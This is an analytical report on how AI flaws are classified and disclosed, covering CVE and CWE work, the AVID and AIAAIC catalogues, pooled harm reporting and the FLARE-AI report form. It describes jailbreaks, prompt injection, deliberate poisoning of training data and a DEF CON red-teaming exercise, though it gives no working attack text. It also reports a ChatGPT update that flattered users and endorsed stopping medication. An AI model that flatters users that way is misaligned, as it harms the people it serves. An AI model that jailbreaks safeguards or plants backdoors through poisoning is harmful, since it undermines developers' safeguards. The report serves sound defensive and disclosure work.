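In July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop for security staff, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. According to CSET, most participants recommended that practitioners "actively experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes" to AI vulnerabilities. They also recommended that researchers who study attacks on AI consult people who work on bias.

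In spring 2024, after the VulnCon vulnerability conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, CVE Board members and others met at a Microsoft office and applied the CVE Program's draft rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities". They concluded that there was "no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the programme's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). Their conclusion did not settle which flaws in a model count as vulnerabilities.

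By August an AI working group was studying that. According to the CVE Program's notes for 21 August, the group considered bugs in AI tools "straightforward". It was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether using a model trained on medical conditions for business problems could be one. It also didn't know how to describe the affected version of an online service that changes every day.

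At the same meeting, someone objected that the Board was supposed to review a charter and vote before a working group formed, and had done neither. The group had begun as a couple of extra meetings to follow up the spring exercise and had kept going, so a member agreed to draft a charter for a vote. This procedural objection also mattered for the criteria, because a charter can settle who may take part and how much authority the group's conclusions have. CNAs would need to know both before relying on the group's advice.

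By December 2024 the group had 30 members, though attendance varied, and had written a survey on what counts as "CVE-able" in AI. According to the CVE Program's notes, one Board member urged the programme to define its limits quickly because outside organisations might otherwise shape them. In January 2025 the Board discussed bringing in more diverse participants, changing meeting times to suit other countries and publishing early ideas so that the final guidance would surprise nobody, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

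The wish to move quickly conflicted with the wish to consult widely, and the work was slow. In June 2025 the group was still writing a "playbook" for sorting reports and assigning identifiers, according to the CVE Program. The group had also collected existing AI-related CVE records to share with the groups responsible for CWE and CVSS.

The Board discussed a draft of the playbook on 1 October 2025, about eighteen months after the Raleigh exercise. The draft, meant for organisations that release products containing AI, covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run malicious code. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. According to the CVE Program's minutes, people still wanted more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided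 whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

Later that month the Board gave the AI group a different problem. CNAs were receiving more poor reports, some written with AI, and the programme relies on what reporters attest instead of testing each claim itself. The CVE Program's minutes for 29 October include ideas such as asking for stronger evidence and marking whether anyone has validated a report. These ideas are sensible, but they concern the use of AI to find bugs, which the group now had to address alongside the unfinished question of flaws in AI.

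### The test in force

To count as a vulnerability, an AI flaw must meet the programme's ordinary definition: an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a condition or behaviour that lets someone breach an explicit or implicit security policy. A CNA must not treat a product's use of AI as "the sole basis for determining assignment". Art Manion, a Board member, presented this as a technology-neutral approach at an October 2024 workshop, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024).

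Several general rules determine how the test applies to AI. Behaviour should not count as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, reducing availability or otherwise breaching security policy. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or mitigation should not count either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. This is probably the most important rule for jailbreaks, since developers admit that their safeguards are imperfect. A jailbreak that exploits a coding error in a safeguard could qualify, but one that only uses wording the safeguard misses probably would not.

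Other rules favour assigning an identifier. CNAs should assign one whether or not a fix exists, which is broader than Transluce's definition. A CNA that can't decide after a reasonable effort should also assign one, so that people can at least discuss the issue. If a consensus forms about such a borderline issue, the programme must consider changing its rules. It already accepts that social and technical changes can create new kinds of vulnerability, as when faster computers made old encryption insecure.

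The rules also partly resolve the August 2024 question about versions. A record can identify the affected product by date, and a tag marks products that exist only as hosted services. But a date is of little use to a customer unless the company publishes when it changed the model.

The CVE rules are harder to apply to weaknesses that several products share. They require a single identifier when products rely on another product's functionality and have no secure way to use it, but a separate one for each faulty product when a secure way exists. A strict reading could put prompt injection in every product built on one model under a single identifier, because nobody has a complete defence. That identifier would be of little use to a company trying to learn whether its own email assistant can leak data. Separate identifiers make more sense where a product makes the problem worse in a way its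 supplier can correct, for example by letting the model send files without the user's approval.

### Should models have identifiers?

Flaws in AI applications already receive CVE identifiers. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts 50 associated with Claude, Anthropic's model. The first three it lists include bugs that let attackers run commands or steal data through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the remedy it gives for each is a newer version. These flaws are much like ordinary software bugs, and the usual CVE process works for them.

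NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers should nearly always be limited to frameworks and applications. For any flaw in a model, it proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack, and a record for each model would repeat what is already widely known.

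NVIDIA draws a comparison with SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes on a dangerous query, not in the database. This helps to show who controls access, but it makes the application's job sound easier than it is, because prompt injection has no proper fix like the one for SQL injection. Recording every such flaw against the application would also move responsibility from model developers to their customers. NVIDIA allows an exception when someone deliberately poisons the training data to plant a hidden behaviour in a particular model, because users can identify and remove the damaged file.

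Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) locate much more of the problem inside the model. In the RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, they examined a generative AI system part by part, from its training data to its user interface, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. Many can be only partly patched and can persist from one version of a model to the next. The researchers judged that training data presents the greatest overall risk, and they called for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management.

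These positions conflict less than they seem to, because cataloguing types of weakness, as RAND does with its 31 classes, is separate from identifying each instance. A weakness that nearly every model shares can have one entry in a list of weaknesses without every model receiving its own CVE identifier, so NVIDIA's complaint about noise would not apply.

### Adding AI to the list of weaknesses

CWE is the obvious place for such entries, and work on it has produced published results faster than work on the CVE playbook. MITRE started CWE and set up an AI working group for it with experts from industry and government. According to a Cisco post, Robust Intelligence, an AI security company now part of Cisco, served on the group's leadership committee. The post also credits MITRE's Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects, and Steve Christey Coley, CWE's technical lead.

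Anyone can submit a proposed weakness. The group discusses whether it is in scope, and the proposal then goes through formal drafting before publication. CWE 4.15, released in July 2024, added CWE-1426, for software that doesn't properly validate what an AI model produces. It also updated CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs poorly, and added AI examples to older entries such as command injection.

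The entry for prompt injection took longer. According to its history from MITRE (2024), one contributor proposed it in March 2023 and another that August. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024, and the AI group gave feedback over several meetings before the entry appeared in CWE 4.16. Agreement may have been easier in CWE than in the CVE Program because contributors can describe a kind of mistake without accusing any supplier of making it.

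### The argument for starting again

Bieringer and colleagues think that adapting established cybersecurity reporting to AI is "doomed to fail". Besides the difficulties of blame and repair, they cite secrecy. Outsiders can often inspect the faulty part of an ordinary program, but checking an AI flaw may require a model or data that the company won't share. They also expect far more incidents, because attackers can have dozens or even hundreds of methods for altering an input, and each query is a new chance to succeed. Engineers, lawyers and press officers could not keep up if they had to discuss every case.

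They suggest demonstrating the cause of a flaw on a public model with independent data. If a private chatbot reveals its training data, for example, a researcher could reproduce the leak on an open model, and other developers could then test their own models. Companies could also collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, which would give everyone time to prepare defences. An independent third party would oversee the reporting and advise those involved.

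The CVE Program handles flaws in AI applications every week, so "doomed" is too strong a word in their case, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that the program can be relevant to machine learning. Its rules give one identifier to each independently fixable vulnerability, however many ways attackers find to use it, so not every successful query would need its own. But someone must first work out which attacks share a cause. This may be impossible for a model, in which case neither the CVE rules nor a reproduction on a public model would work well.

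### AI companies as finders of bugs

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. Infosecurity Magazine named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Anthropic had just launched Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing. Johannes Clos of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said he would welcome AI companies as CNAs and mentioned Anthropic because it had found vulnerabilities. Both officials were mainly interested in AI companies reporting flaws in other people's software.

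The same is true of the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies. Most of its rules deal with bugs that a company's AI finds in ordinary products. The company must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. If the supplier is a CNA, the company may not assign an identifier. Otherwise, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may assign the identifier itself if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.

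One rule in the pilot, which would also be useful for AI flaws, is that a participant should not assign an identifier merely because an attack is technically possible. A finding doesn't qualify if the necessary set-up is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. This is stricter than the general advice to assign when in doubt, and it makes sense for a company whose AI could produce thousands of reports. Applied to prompt injection, the rule would direct attention to what deployed products let a model do. It is difficult to apply to agents because they are new and companies keep giving them more access, so a set-up that seems unrealistic one year may be common the next.

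The pilot doesn't determine whether a jailbreak of a participant's own model is a vulnerability. If an AI company also became the CNA for its own products, the general rules would give it the right of first refusal on reports about those products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group working on vulnerabilities in AI agents, has become a CNA, but initially only for its own software tools, according to SecurityBrief UK.

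More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online conference that the programme held on 30 July 2026, again about AI that discovers vulnerabilities. They included researchers, maintainers, suppliers, officials and corporate users. Participants described reports increasing tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false claims, though some said AI also helped them draft records and reproduce bugs. The CVE Program (2026) reports no clear consensus on how far to change the programme. Participants mentioned flaws in AI itself only briefly, for example in written comments about prompt attacks and data leaks.

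The conference also showed that it will be hard to automate decisions about weakness type. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at detecting that code is vulnerable than at choosing the right CWE entry. They often find the correct family of weaknesses but pick the wrong entry within it. Participants were already struggling to process reports of ordinary bugs, so they would have little time for disputes about chatbots.

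### The sample flaws

Under the current rules, the three invented flaws would probably be sorted as the table shows.

| Flaw | CVE identifier? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: bug that lets outsiders run commands on the server | Yes | An attacker gains access, and the supplier can correct the code |
| B: jailbreak that reveals what a scanner would find | Probably not | It gets past an imperfect safeguard |
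| C: biased ranking of job applicants | No | It has no security impact |

Flaw A goes first to the supplier of the model-serving software. The only likely complication is that CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so a tool that a company wrote and used only internally would not qualify for one.

Whether B gets a CVE identifier could depend on its cause. The developer's rules forbid the model's answer, and if those rules are a security policy, the jailbreak has breached it. But the rule on imperfect detection weighs against an identifier unless the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation error. The small amount of help the attacker received isn't decisive, because an identifier doesn't require high severity.

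Flaw C would be excluded even if the bias kept thousands of people from getting a job interview. But if someone had deliberately poisoned the training data to produce the same rankings, that would damage the system's integrity, and a CNA might well assign an identifier. The applicants would suffer the same harm in both cases and could not find out which had happened.

### How far to extend the programme

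The practical argument for using the CVE Program is strong. Companies already have staff and tools that follow its records. CVE identifiers would have helped users of the AI coding tools whose makers paid bounties for flaws but published no warning. The CVE Program also has a dispute process, covers flaws that nobody can fix, and can change its rules as opinion changes. A new body would need years to build all this, and suppliers might ignore it.

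The CVE Program's focus on security is a serious limitation, but widening the definition alone would not remove it. CNAs employ people who can tell whether a bug gives an attacker access to a server, but few of them know how to test a hiring tool for discrimination. The Board also appears to have no members who represent rejected applicants, and records about bias would reach security teams that have no authority over hiring. It would be better to keep CVE for flaws with a security impact and give other flaws a parallel identifier, linking the two when a case belongs in both.

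AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes reusing the CVE process for machine-learning flaws that fall outside the classic definition of a vulnerability, and describes the process as mostly untested. Public-interest catalogues such as AVID already record some of these flaws. Anyone who adopts the CVE process for them should reconsider the supplier's right of first refusal. Otherwise, the company that sells a hiring assistant would be the first to decide whether the assistant discriminates, and an applicant who had seen only a rejection would be unlikely to open a dispute.

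## Public-interest catalogues and the people affected

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a free public catalogue launched in January 2023, lists many flaws that the CVE Program leaves out. Its parent, the American non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), aims to help communities "recognize, diagnose, and manage vulnerabilities in AI that affects them", according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (AVAR)* (2025). A small group built the first version of its website over the 2022 holidays, and AVID opened with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. AIAAIC, an older public repository, starts from the harm that AI has done. Both catalogues are meant to serve people outside the security profession, but those people find it hard to contribute to either.

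### How AVID classifies a flaw

AVID's *Database* distinguishes reports, which record one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence, from vulnerabilities, which are recurring failure modes. Reports have four grades of evidence. An "issue" relies on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. The grades don't indicate severity, so a single person's account of a disastrous failure would still be an issue, the lowest grade.

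AVID's taxonomy has three domains: security, ethics and performance. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of it. The effect view is for auditors, who want to know what kind of risk a system poses. The lifecycle view is for developers and has six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

For example, the record AVID-2022-V001 concerns gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model. One detection report measured the bias in how the model completed sentences, and another found that the model reinforced gender stereotypes about professions. In the effect view, AVID (2022) files the vulnerability under ethics, in the subcategory "group fairness". In the lifecycle view, it files it under evaluation, the fifth stage. Testers presumably found the bias at that stage, since the cause is more likely to lie in the training data. This could mislead a developer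 looking for the stage to repair.

The identifiers help readers catch even small mistakes. OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* uses the same record as an example but cites report R0002 where AVID lists R0003. Anyone can look up R0002 and see that it describes a test of a different model.

The record has no information about who was harmed by the bias or which products used the model. It lists Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the deployer, but the developer's name is blank. An auditor could use the record to repeat the tests, but a woman whose job application had gone through a product built on the model would not learn that the record concerned her.

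### The 2026 rebuild

Until 2026, every AVID record had to fit AVID's own taxonomy. The database now has a library of taxonomies, and AVID's own is only one of them, as Subho Majumdar, one of the founders, explains in *What's New in AVID*. A security team can sort the records by CVSS score, a policy team by regulatory category and an engineer by lifecycle stage. Other organisations can add their own schemes in a standard machine-readable format. For example, AVID (2026) files a memory error in PaddlePaddle, a toolkit for building AI, under its own "software vulnerability" category, gives it a CVSS score of 7.1 and links it to the matching CWE entry. The AI Incident Database, another public catalogue, also applies several schemes to its records, as its *List of taxonomies* shows.

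Giving one record several labels settles much of the disagreement about type, because nobody has to give up a preferred set of categories. It helps less with two other decisions that shared criteria have to cover: whether to include the record in a catalogue and whether to call it a vulnerability. AVID has postponed the second decision. It publishes all new submissions as reports and has stopped adding vulnerabilities because, according to Majumdar, the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

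ARVA had proposed a way to reach agreement in 2023, when it told a US government agency that a database of AI vulnerabilities needed a process for judging them, with editors accountable to outsiders and standards set by many kinds of stakeholder (Anderson, *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*). Columbia University's Brown Institute funded work on a community-led taxonomy and editorial process, which it describes in *AVID*. Three years later, AVID has much better software but still no agreed definition of a vulnerability. Waiting is more honest than announcing a definition that others would ignore, but it leaves companies unsure whether they must treat a biased model as a vulnerability.

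Severity scores have a similar problem. AVID (2026) includes a bug with a CVSS score of 9.9 in GitLab, a service for managing code, but the gender bias record has no score. Anyone who ranks the records by score will see the GitLab bug near the top and may never reach the gender bias record.

AVID includes the GitLab bug because many teams use GitLab to manage AI projects, and an attacker could tamper with what they build. That reasoning would admit a large share of the world's software, and the bug already had a CVE identifier. Meanwhile, AVID has narrowed its scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, AI agents and the tools for building them. The older entries it keeps as "legacy" include an algorithm for evaluating New York teachers, scheduling software used at Starbucks and a predictive policing system.

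Majumdar explains the change by saying that general-purpose systems now cause many of the consequential failures. The rebuild added 277 reports, mainly software bugs with CVE identifiers, jailbreaks and the results of automated tests. A few of the 2026 reports measure bias. AVID can now accommodate more taxonomies, but it has less room for the narrow systems used to judge workers, tenants and suspects, which communities have often complained about.

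Each new taxonomy also creates work, because someone has to match AVID's records to it. Until they do, a regulator who searches by its own categories will miss records that are in the database. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 categories.

### Criticism of the categories

Pispa and Halunen published the most detailed criticism of AVID in 2024, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*. They argued that AVID covered only the development of a model and so had no place for faults that appear later, such as a sensor gradually degrading. They found some categories too broad, like environmental safety, and others too narrow, like excessive queries. They also asked what the actual vulnerability was when a system could not explain its decisions.

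The first objection was overstated even then, since AVID already had entries on a fatal self-driving car crash and a warehouse robot accident. The taxonomy has a deployment stage, which AVID uses for the GitLab bug. It still has no maintenance stage, so a fault in the original release and one that develops over three years of use would go under the same stage. The rebuild doesn't correct the categories that Pispa and Halunen disliked, but it lets users choose another scheme.

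A missing explanation may not help an attacker, but it can prevent the person harmed from discovering other flaws. In one of AVID's older entries, Israel's tax authority used an algorithm to fine a farmer and reportedly refused to explain the amount. Without an explanation, the farmer could not tell whether the fine was wrong.

Pispa and Halunen proposed a taxonomy that includes fairness, but its seven-step scale of effects measures how far a system departs from its creator's intention and how much control an attacker gains. A hiring assistant that ranks one ethnic group lower would fall well below the top of the scale because no attacker controls it.

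### Starting from harm

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open resource, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) used its more than 1,500 cases to develop a taxonomy that the public could understand.

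More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and took part in a personal capacity. They met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, compared existing taxonomies and consulted human rights charters, then showed a draft to experts at universities, news publishers and non-governmental organisations.

To test the draft, members of the group classified the same incidents and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Nine rounds between February and April 2024 produced more than 1,000 classifications of 39 incidents. The group used a standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, to find contentious definitions, but its account of the tests gives no average score. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when it was published, so the tests don't show whether the public can use it.

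The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Theft of someone's identity |
| Physical | Bodily injury |
| Psychological | Addiction |
| Reputational | Defamation |
| Financial and business | Loss of an opportunity, such as a job |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination |
| Societal and cultural | Widespread job losses |
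| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs |
| Environmental | Damage to the environment |

One incident can involve several harms, and whoever classifies it marks each one as actual or potential. FLARE-AI, the common report form, also uses these categories.

A catalogue that starts from harm includes cases in which nothing is broken. An AI system that works exactly as its maker intended may still put people out of work, and a data centre may strain the local water supply even if its models have no faults. But a dangerous bug that nobody has exploited could be listed only as a potential harm, and only if public sources suggested that harm was reasonably likely, so a security team that relied on such a catalogue would learn about many bugs too late.

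The AIAAIC taxonomy also describes what happened to people, but not the cause or who should fix it. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest adding causes later. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses 202 AIAAIC incidents to classify causes, responsible parties and the sources that disclosed each incident. A developer would need that information, as well as the type of harm, to decide what to repair.

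### From one complaint to a pattern

The simplest way for an affected person to take part is to file a report. Early contributors to AVID found its long form a burden, so the rebuild includes a tool that drafts a report from a web address. This helps a researcher who has published a finding, but a rejected job applicant usually has no web page to submit. Abercrombie and colleagues describe AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as the only two tools through which people can report incidents based on media coverage. AIAAIC also accepts court records and research. An affected person may therefore have to interest a journalist, lawyer or academic before filing a report.

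A single report may prove little, because one bad experience could be an accident. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting many people's reports about one system and looking for patterns. An administrator decides who may report, combines the reports over time, and acts when they show a certain kind of problem. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity. Incident databases, by contrast, collect separate events involving many systems. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the researchers still knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

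In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse dangerous ideas, including stopping medication. So many people posted examples online that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that social media served as a crude way to pool reports. But the flattery affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts, and a flaw that affects only a small group or is dull to read about may never attract such attention.

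Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding a harmed group. It compares the group's share of reports with its share of everyone who used the system or was subject to it. The two shares are related as follows:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative rate of harm × relative rate of reporting

The relative rate of harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for the whole population. The relative rate of reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the number for the whole population. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 20% of applicants for a job but files 35% of the complaints, so its share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of applicants. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case of harm as applicants in general, its rate of harm must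 be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The same equation shows how the method can fail. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but files half as many reports per case, the two effects cancel and its share of reports looks normal. People who fear retaliation or have never heard of the reporting scheme could easily underreport in this way.

The test can run after every new report, without waiting for a study to finish. It limits the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group, even when it checks many groups at once. Dai and colleagues tried it on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% and looked for groups with at least twice their expected share of reports. Depending on the version, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between late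 February and late March 2021. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for and had government figures from which to estimate the age and sex of vaccinated people. An outsider studying a hiring tool would not normally have similar figures for applicants.

### Who has to act on the reports

Two American government databases show that officials need to look for patterns in reports as well as collect them. The consumer finance regulator's database passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond and might give the complainant a refund. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing these complaints together, though academics have found troubling patterns in them. Officials who run the vaccine database watch for unusual numbers of reports and investigate when they find them, which makes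 their system much better at discovering a problem that affects thousands of people.

Who runs a catalogue affects what happens to the problems it records. A developer has the most information and can change the system, but it can also keep embarrassing results secret. An independent group can publish what it finds or help to start a lawsuit, but it can't repair the system and may run out of money. Mozilla's volunteers collected data showing that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything because of the study. FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect, helping drivers to organise and influencing legislation. UberCheats, a browser extension praised for a similar purpose, no longer exists.

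People can also help write the criteria. According to AVID, ARVA held workshops in 2023, including one at the Mozilla Festival and two at an academic conference with partners such as UNICEF, and started a working group on its taxonomy that July. AIAAIC's open call let anyone volunteer. Both are more open than a company's internal process, but an open invitation tends to reach people who already follow the subject. The AIAAIC taxonomy has 16 authors, of whom 13 list a university affiliation and the others list Volkswagen, India's telecommunications department and AIAAIC. All 16 may care a great deal about rejected applicants or people wrongly arrested by the police, but no such group chose them as its representatives.

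Lack of time is probably the main barrier to affected people contributing to these catalogues. The AIAAIC taxonomy took hundreds of hours of unpaid work, and Abercrombie and colleagues admit this may not be sustainable. A professor can often count such work as part of the job, while a warehouse worker would have to give up evenings or wages. Paying participants would help but could make the project dependent on its funders. To avoid this, the AIAAIC group took no company or government funding.

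Technical language is another obstacle. Few job applicants would recognise their own problem in an entry called "Gender Bias in Sentence Completion Tasks performed by bert-base-uncased". AIAAIC's categories, such as discrimination and loss of an opportunity, are much easier to understand. A catalogue could give each entry a technical title for engineers and a plain description of who might be affected.

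Neither AVID nor AIAAIC appears to have given affected people a binding vote. The AIAAIC group worked by rough consensus, in which members have to consider objections but don't all have to agree. Formal standards bodies have rules for balancing different interests, but a vote among people harmed by AI would be hard to organise because many of them don't know that AI has harmed them. Even a successful vote on AIAAIC's categories would not require any company to use them.

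Dai and colleagues suggest a more practical source of influence, which is to let the public object after a system is in use. They compare AI systems to governments, which need the continuing consent of the people they govern. An employer could apply this by promising to suspend a hiring tool if complaints from any group crossed a published threshold. Applicants would not have to attend meetings, and their complaints would have a definite effect. The employer would still choose the threshold, so applicants' representatives should have a say in setting it.

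### Flaws A, B and C in the two catalogues

The catalogues would probably handle the three sample flaws as follows.

| Flaw | AVID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| A: bug that lets outsiders run commands on the server | A report under security, with CVSS and CWE labels | No entry until there is public evidence of harm; then perhaps damage to business operations or loss of privacy |
| B: jailbreak that reveals what a scanner would find | A report, probably under security; an issue or a measurement, depending on the testing | Probably no entry, since it has little effect on anyone |
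| C: biased ranking of job applicants | A report under ethics, "group fairness", if the assistant uses general-purpose AI | Discrimination and loss of an opportunity, once someone has documented the bias |

AVID would keep a record of flaw B even though Microsoft and Google would probably reject it. Other developers could then test their own models for the same weakness. AIAAIC catalogues harm, so it has little reason to include B.

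Flaw C fits AIAAIC's categories well, but whether it falls within AVID's new scope may depend on the software. A hiring assistant built on a chatbot model would qualify, while an older ranking program with the same bias might not. Applicants would usually have no way of knowing which kind the employer had used.

An applicant harmed by flaw C knows her qualifications and that the employer rejected her, and she may know that the employer uses AI. She normally can't see the other applications, her position in the ranking or how much the recruiter relied on that ranking, so she can't tell whether she was rejected because of the software or because another candidate was better. If she files a report, she does so in good faith but with very little evidence.

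A hundred such reports would be more useful, but whoever pooled them would need to know the ethnic make-up of all the applicants. The employer may refuse to share this or may never have collected it. It would also help to know how many of the complainants were qualified, because rejecting an unqualified applicant is not evidence of bias. Dai and colleagues note that discrimination cases over algorithms often begin with individuals and then proceed as class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a whole group. Pooled complaints could help a lawyer find enough people to start a class action, and a court could then order the employer to hand over its records.

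The vendor, the employer or an independent auditor with access to the hiring assistant could test it more directly, without relying on complaints, by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. They could do this in an afternoon, and the results would support a measurement or a detection in AVID. Complaints would still help the auditor choose which employer and which groups to examine.

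A published finding would not automatically reach the people the assistant had ranked lower. In its 2023 comments, ARVA wanted the body that judged vulnerabilities to warn affected communities, help developers fix the flaw or choose safer options for their systems, and bring people together to discuss how an AI system was being used and offer recourse to those it had harmed. Anderson presents these as goals, and Majumdar's account of the rebuild does not mention such a body. For flaw C, only the employer could easily write to all the applicants, because it has their addresses. A rule on responding to such flaws would therefore have to place a duty on the employer as well as on the company that built the assistant.

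## FLARE-AI, a report form designed with 32 organisations

Public catalogues depend on people reporting flaws, which can be tedious. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen AI companies might need a day or more to fill out all their forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. On 1 July 2026 they released a demo of FLARE-AI, a single form that produces one report for many recipients. Its designers consulted 49 experts and published a detailed account of where those experts disagreed.

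### Two proposals and a trial

FLARE-AI grew out of two earlier proposals. The first, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), proposed that each developer publish a detailed model card, a document stating its system's purpose and limits. Any unexpected behaviour outside that purpose and scope would count as a flaw. A developer that advertised an image generator as free of demographic bias would have to deal with reports of bias, while one that openly released a model without protections could refuse reports of prompt injection.

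Under this process, the person reporting a flaw submits sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer may reject the report, for example because the samples are unrepresentative, but the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer would not show to an outsider. If a report succeeds, software reruns the samples from time to time, because a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

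One weakness is that a developer could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues' partial remedy was a "common use" clause. If enough people used a general-purpose model for some task, that task would come within scope even if the developer had never intended it. A chatbot's developer could not then dismiss evidence of flaw C, the biased hiring assistant, by saying the chatbot was never meant for hiring. But Cattell and colleagues didn't say how many users would be enough. They also thought that a report of slight bias in a hiring model might fail if the error was within industry standards, which would make industry norms the measure of acceptable bias.

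In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tested the process on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). A panel from the institute and its partner UL Research Institutes judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model's documentation.

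The panel had to change its criteria on the first day. Most participants tried to get past the model's safeguards, and many submitted a single prompt that had produced something harmful. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, since one bad answer could be chance. To keep people interested, it introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and kept $500 for systematic failures. But participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single examples. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later restriction, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

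This was a good test of the criteria because money depended on them, and people quickly found the gaps. It also showed that judging takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. Some decisions had no technical answer. For example, certain depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in some cultures but acceptable or even celebrated in others.

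The second proposal appeared in March 2025, with 34 authors whose affiliations covered 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three requests:

1. Researchers should use a standard flaw report, including figures on how often a bad output appears.
2. Developers should promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and should pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.
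3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to everyone affected, set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and help to settle requests for more time.

Longpre wanted researchers to use the form and companies to change their policies. The proposal "can't just be a framework on paper", he said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI implements the first request and part of the third.

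### Twelve reporting systems

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, and the rest to security bodies, public databases and the OECD. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine have a way to make reported problems public, and eight have arrangements to share reports or coordinate responses with other organisations.

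The last figure is generous because it includes the security channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even though the same survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

The systems also differ greatly in length, as a selection shows. Ranges appear where some questions depend on earlier answers.

| System | Anonymous reports? | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
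|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security form) | No | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic (security form) | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Google | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | No | 15 | 53 | 19 |
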